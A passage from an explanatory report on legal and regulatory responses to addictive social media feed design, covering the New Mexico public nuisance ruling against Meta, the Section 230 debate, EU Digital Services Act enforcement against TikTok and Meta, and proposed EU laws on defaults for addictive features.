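The August ruling rests on *public nuisance* law, which covers conduct that interferes with something everyone has a right to, such as clean air or a clear road. Biedscheid compared Meta to a factory and the harm to children to pollution that spreads beyond the platforms to the rest of the internet and the physical world. He located the nuisance in the ranking objective itself, writing that the platforms' purpose and effect is to "optimize engagement, including in ways that are detrimental to teenagers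 ...", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million*.

A judge who finds a public nuisance can order the defendant to reduce it. Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to stop sending minors notifications at night and during school hours, hide the number of likes on their posts, and limit minors to 90 hours of use a month. He also required Meta to issue monthly warnings about the platforms' risks and report to the court twice a year. But he did not order Meta to change its algorithm, endless scroll or autoplay.

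He gave two reasons. KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that he repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because changing how Meta selects posts would affect what people see. According to the Associated Press in ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026), he also noted that other social media companies use the same features, so restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage. The second reason is a version of the competition argument. If an operator loses users by holding back, a remedy for one company may just move teenagers to another.

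The court-ordered remedies limit use and add warnings, but largely leave in place the design found to cause the harm. The time limit of 90 hours a month will affect only heavy users, because it allows about three hours a day, almost four times the average that Meta's internal milestones projected for Instagram in 2026. The order on notifications could do more, since it removes an interruption instead of asking a teenager to resist it.

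The changes apply only to children in New Mexico, and Meta has no deadline for introducing them. Meta said it disagreed with the ruling, remained confident in its record of protecting teenagers and would appeal. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expects the appeal to take months or even years.

### Is a feed's design speech?

Some critics who dislike Meta still think these verdicts are dangerous. Mike Masnick, who founded the technology blog Techdirt, argues that the distinction between design and content does not hold up. He imagines an Instagram with the same scroll, notifications and recommendations, but only videos of paint drying. He argues that nobody would get hooked or sue, so the harm must come from the content, which Section 230 protects. The legal scholar Eric Goldman, whom Masnick quotes, argues that a service makes editorial decisions when it arranges other people's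 posts, as a newspaper does when it chooses its front page, so the line between design and publishing "seems illusory".

Masnick worries mainly about everyone other than Meta. Every search engine ranks results, every email provider filters spam, and even a small forum that puts the newest post first has made a design choice. If people can sue over such choices, a hobbyist who runs a forum can be sued on the same legal theory as Meta but doesn't have Meta's lawyers.

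The paint-drying example shows that a design needs gripping content to do harm, but the design may still contribute to that harm. We regulate car engines even though a car can't speed without fuel. Piccardi and colleagues changed how people on X felt about the opposing party just by moving hostile posts up or down their feeds. But their experiment also supports Goldman's argument, because it changed which opinions people saw first. A court that ordered Meta to do the same would be deciding how prominent some political speech should be.

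The argument is weaker against features that work the same way whatever the post contains. An order to stop notifications at 2 a.m. doesn't favour any opinion. Autoplay and endless scroll arguably belong in this group too, although Biedscheid treated them as protected. His ruling suggests that the critics' fears about the end of Section 230 are premature, because that law is a large part of why he left the algorithm alone.

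### What European law already requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates recommender systems directly, so the EU doesn't have to fit the problem into the law of nuisance. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, these platforms must assess the serious risks their services create, including risks from their recommender systems to people's physical and mental well-being. They must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, explain the main criteria their recommenders use, and offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling the user. Article 25 also prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate people.

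These rules don't specify what a platform must maximise, so it could rank entirely by watch time and still comply if it had assessed the risks and done enough to address them.

A Dutch court has enforced the duty to offer users a feed without profiling. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, complained that Facebook and Instagram made this feed hard to find and switched back to the personalised one when people closed the app or moved to another section. In October 2025 the court, in Amsterdam, found that this broke the Digital Services Act. It ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to keep it in place once a user had chosen it, or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal and argued that such questions belonged to the European Commission, not national courts.

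The order was binding, but it came from fast-track proceedings and covered only the Netherlands. It also concerned people who had already decided against the personalised feed. This is an unusually clear case of an interface working against its users' considered judgement, because the app discarded a preference they had stated.

### The Commission's preliminary findings

The Commission has challenged the recommenders themselves in three sets of preliminary findings in 2026. The company concerned can read the evidence and reply. The Commission can fine it only after a final decision, and the fine can be up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

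| Date | Service | Concern | Changes the Commission wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Addictive design | Disable endless scroll over time, add effective breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender |
| 10 July | Instagram and Facebook | Addictive design | Turn off autoplay and endless scroll by default, add effective breaks and make the recommender less engagement-oriented |
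| 6 November | TikTok | Rabbit holes | Rely more on what users say they want, stop using watch time as a signal, improve the controls and test the system regularly |

In both cases about addictive design, the European Commission objected to what the company had ignored as well as to what it had built. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) says that TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. This complicates proposals to reward return visits, because the Commission treats frequent opening as a possible sign of compulsive use, while Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues would treat some of it as evidence that users value the app.

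The Commission also found that people could easily dismiss the screen-time tools of all three apps. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), this was true even of the tools that Meta switches on by default for teenagers. Switching a tool on by default does little good if teenagers can dismiss it with one tap when they are tempted to keep using the app.

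TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every means available (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). Its parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025. The largest possible fine on that amount would be about $11 billion, nearly twelve times what New Mexico's courts have ordered Meta to pay. It is unclear whether the Commission could defend such a fine. One legal commentator on Verfassungsblog (2026) called the legal basis of the findings against Meta contestable and thought the announcement was better understood as strategy and symbolism.

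The scientific basis is also weaker than the Commission suggests when it says that these features shift the brain into "autopilot mode". For instance, the experiment that attributed 31% of social media use to self-control problems didn't test endless scroll or autoplay separately.

### Taking watch time out of the ranking

The Commission's November findings come closest to a direct order to change the ranking objective. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission found that TikTok gives more weight to how long people watch than to their explicit requests to see less of something.

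Predicted watch time can outweigh the "not interested" button, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a feed gives each video 1 point for every ten seconds of predicted viewing and deducts 20 points times the chance that the viewer will press the button. A distressed teenager is predicted to watch a sad video for 40 seconds and a funny one for 15, so the videos earn 4 points and 1.5 points before any deduction. The funny video would come first only if the chance of her rejecting the sad one were more than one in eight. Hardly anyone presses the button that often, however unwelcome the videos are.

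TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct and intuitive control over what they see, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. The audits with automated accounts and the data donated by users both favour the Commission's position on the role of watch time.

Removing watch time altogether might bring back the problem of misleading titles. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, which rewarded such titles, and then added watch time to the ranking to correct this. Cunningham and colleagues report that the change lost some clicks in the short run but brought more people back in the long run. An app that plays one video after another gets few clicks, so without watch time it would have to depend on likes, shares, surveys and buttons, which are much scarcer. TikTok could instead ignore watch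 time only for sensitive subjects such as self-harm and dieting, much as Facebook stopped counting predicted comments and shares on political posts.

### Off-switch or safe default

The Commission has also proposed two new laws. Neither is in force, and the European Parliament and the member states can still change both. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

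The first is the KIDS Act, which the Commission presented on 17 September 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU plan seeks sweeping restrictions on under-18s’ use of social media*, it would ban addictive features and profiling-based feeds for everyone under 18. The banned features would include endless scroll without stopping points and notifications during sleeping hours. Children could open their own social media accounts only from the age of 15. From 13, they could have a "mini account" under a parent's account, limited to an hour of screen time a day, about a third of what the New Mexico judge allowed.

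The second is the Digital Fairness Act of 11 November, which covers adults too. According to the law firm Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would require services to let people turn off features such as autoplay and notifications that aren't directly related to their own activity. A service that didn't would be acting unfairly by definition. Authorities wouldn't have to show that the design was likely to distort an average consumer's decision, according to National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act*. This would spare them the hardest part of the problem, proving what someone would have chosen without the design.

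Technology companies argued that no new law was needed, because Article 25 and older consumer rules already prohibit manipulation. The EUobserver opinion piece *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* responds that proving manipulation takes years, and that companies meanwhile introduce new designs faster than authorities can deal with the old ones.

The main dispute now is whether addictive features should be on or off by default. According to Olson's April 2026 newspaper column *Hold line on digital fairness*, an earlier draft would have turned them off for everyone and let people switch them back on. The final proposal leaves them on and lets adults turn them off. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, called this a "historic mistake", The Brussels Times reports. The Social Democrats want feeds without personalisation to be the default and addictive features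 to require explicit consent. Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, replied that many people want these features and that for adults "we want choice and transparency".

Meta has some revealing figures on what defaults do. It tested a setting that hides the number of likes on posts. When people had to turn the setting on, 0.72% did. When it was already on, 35% left it that way, according to an internal document from 2021 that Cunningham and colleagues quote. If the two groups were otherwise alike, they divide roughly as follows:

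- About 1% wanted the counts hidden enough to change the setting.
- About 65% wanted to see them enough to change it back.
- About 34% went along with whatever Meta had chosen.

These numbers support both sides. An off-switch would have affected almost nobody, while a safe default would have changed what a third of people saw. But nearly two-thirds undid the safe default, so Virkkunen is right that many people want such features, at least judging by what they choose. These results are for like counts, though, and may not apply to endless scroll. Someone who turns scrolling back on late at night may be acting on the same impulse that the default was meant to check.

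A default without personalisation would hurt operators much more than hiding like counts would. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed for years, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. The proportion of abusive material in what they saw was also about 8% higher. The Social Democrats' proposal could therefore reduce unwanted use but make the remaining use somewhat worse, unless the default feed still ranked posts partly by quality.

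An app could also ask each adult to pick a setting before the first session, instead of choosing for them. Platforms that introduced controls at sign-up, prompted people to use them or displayed them beside each post have seen people use them more, in one case up to ten times as much. Under the model of two selves, asking before the first video starts would also let the deliberate self make the choice.
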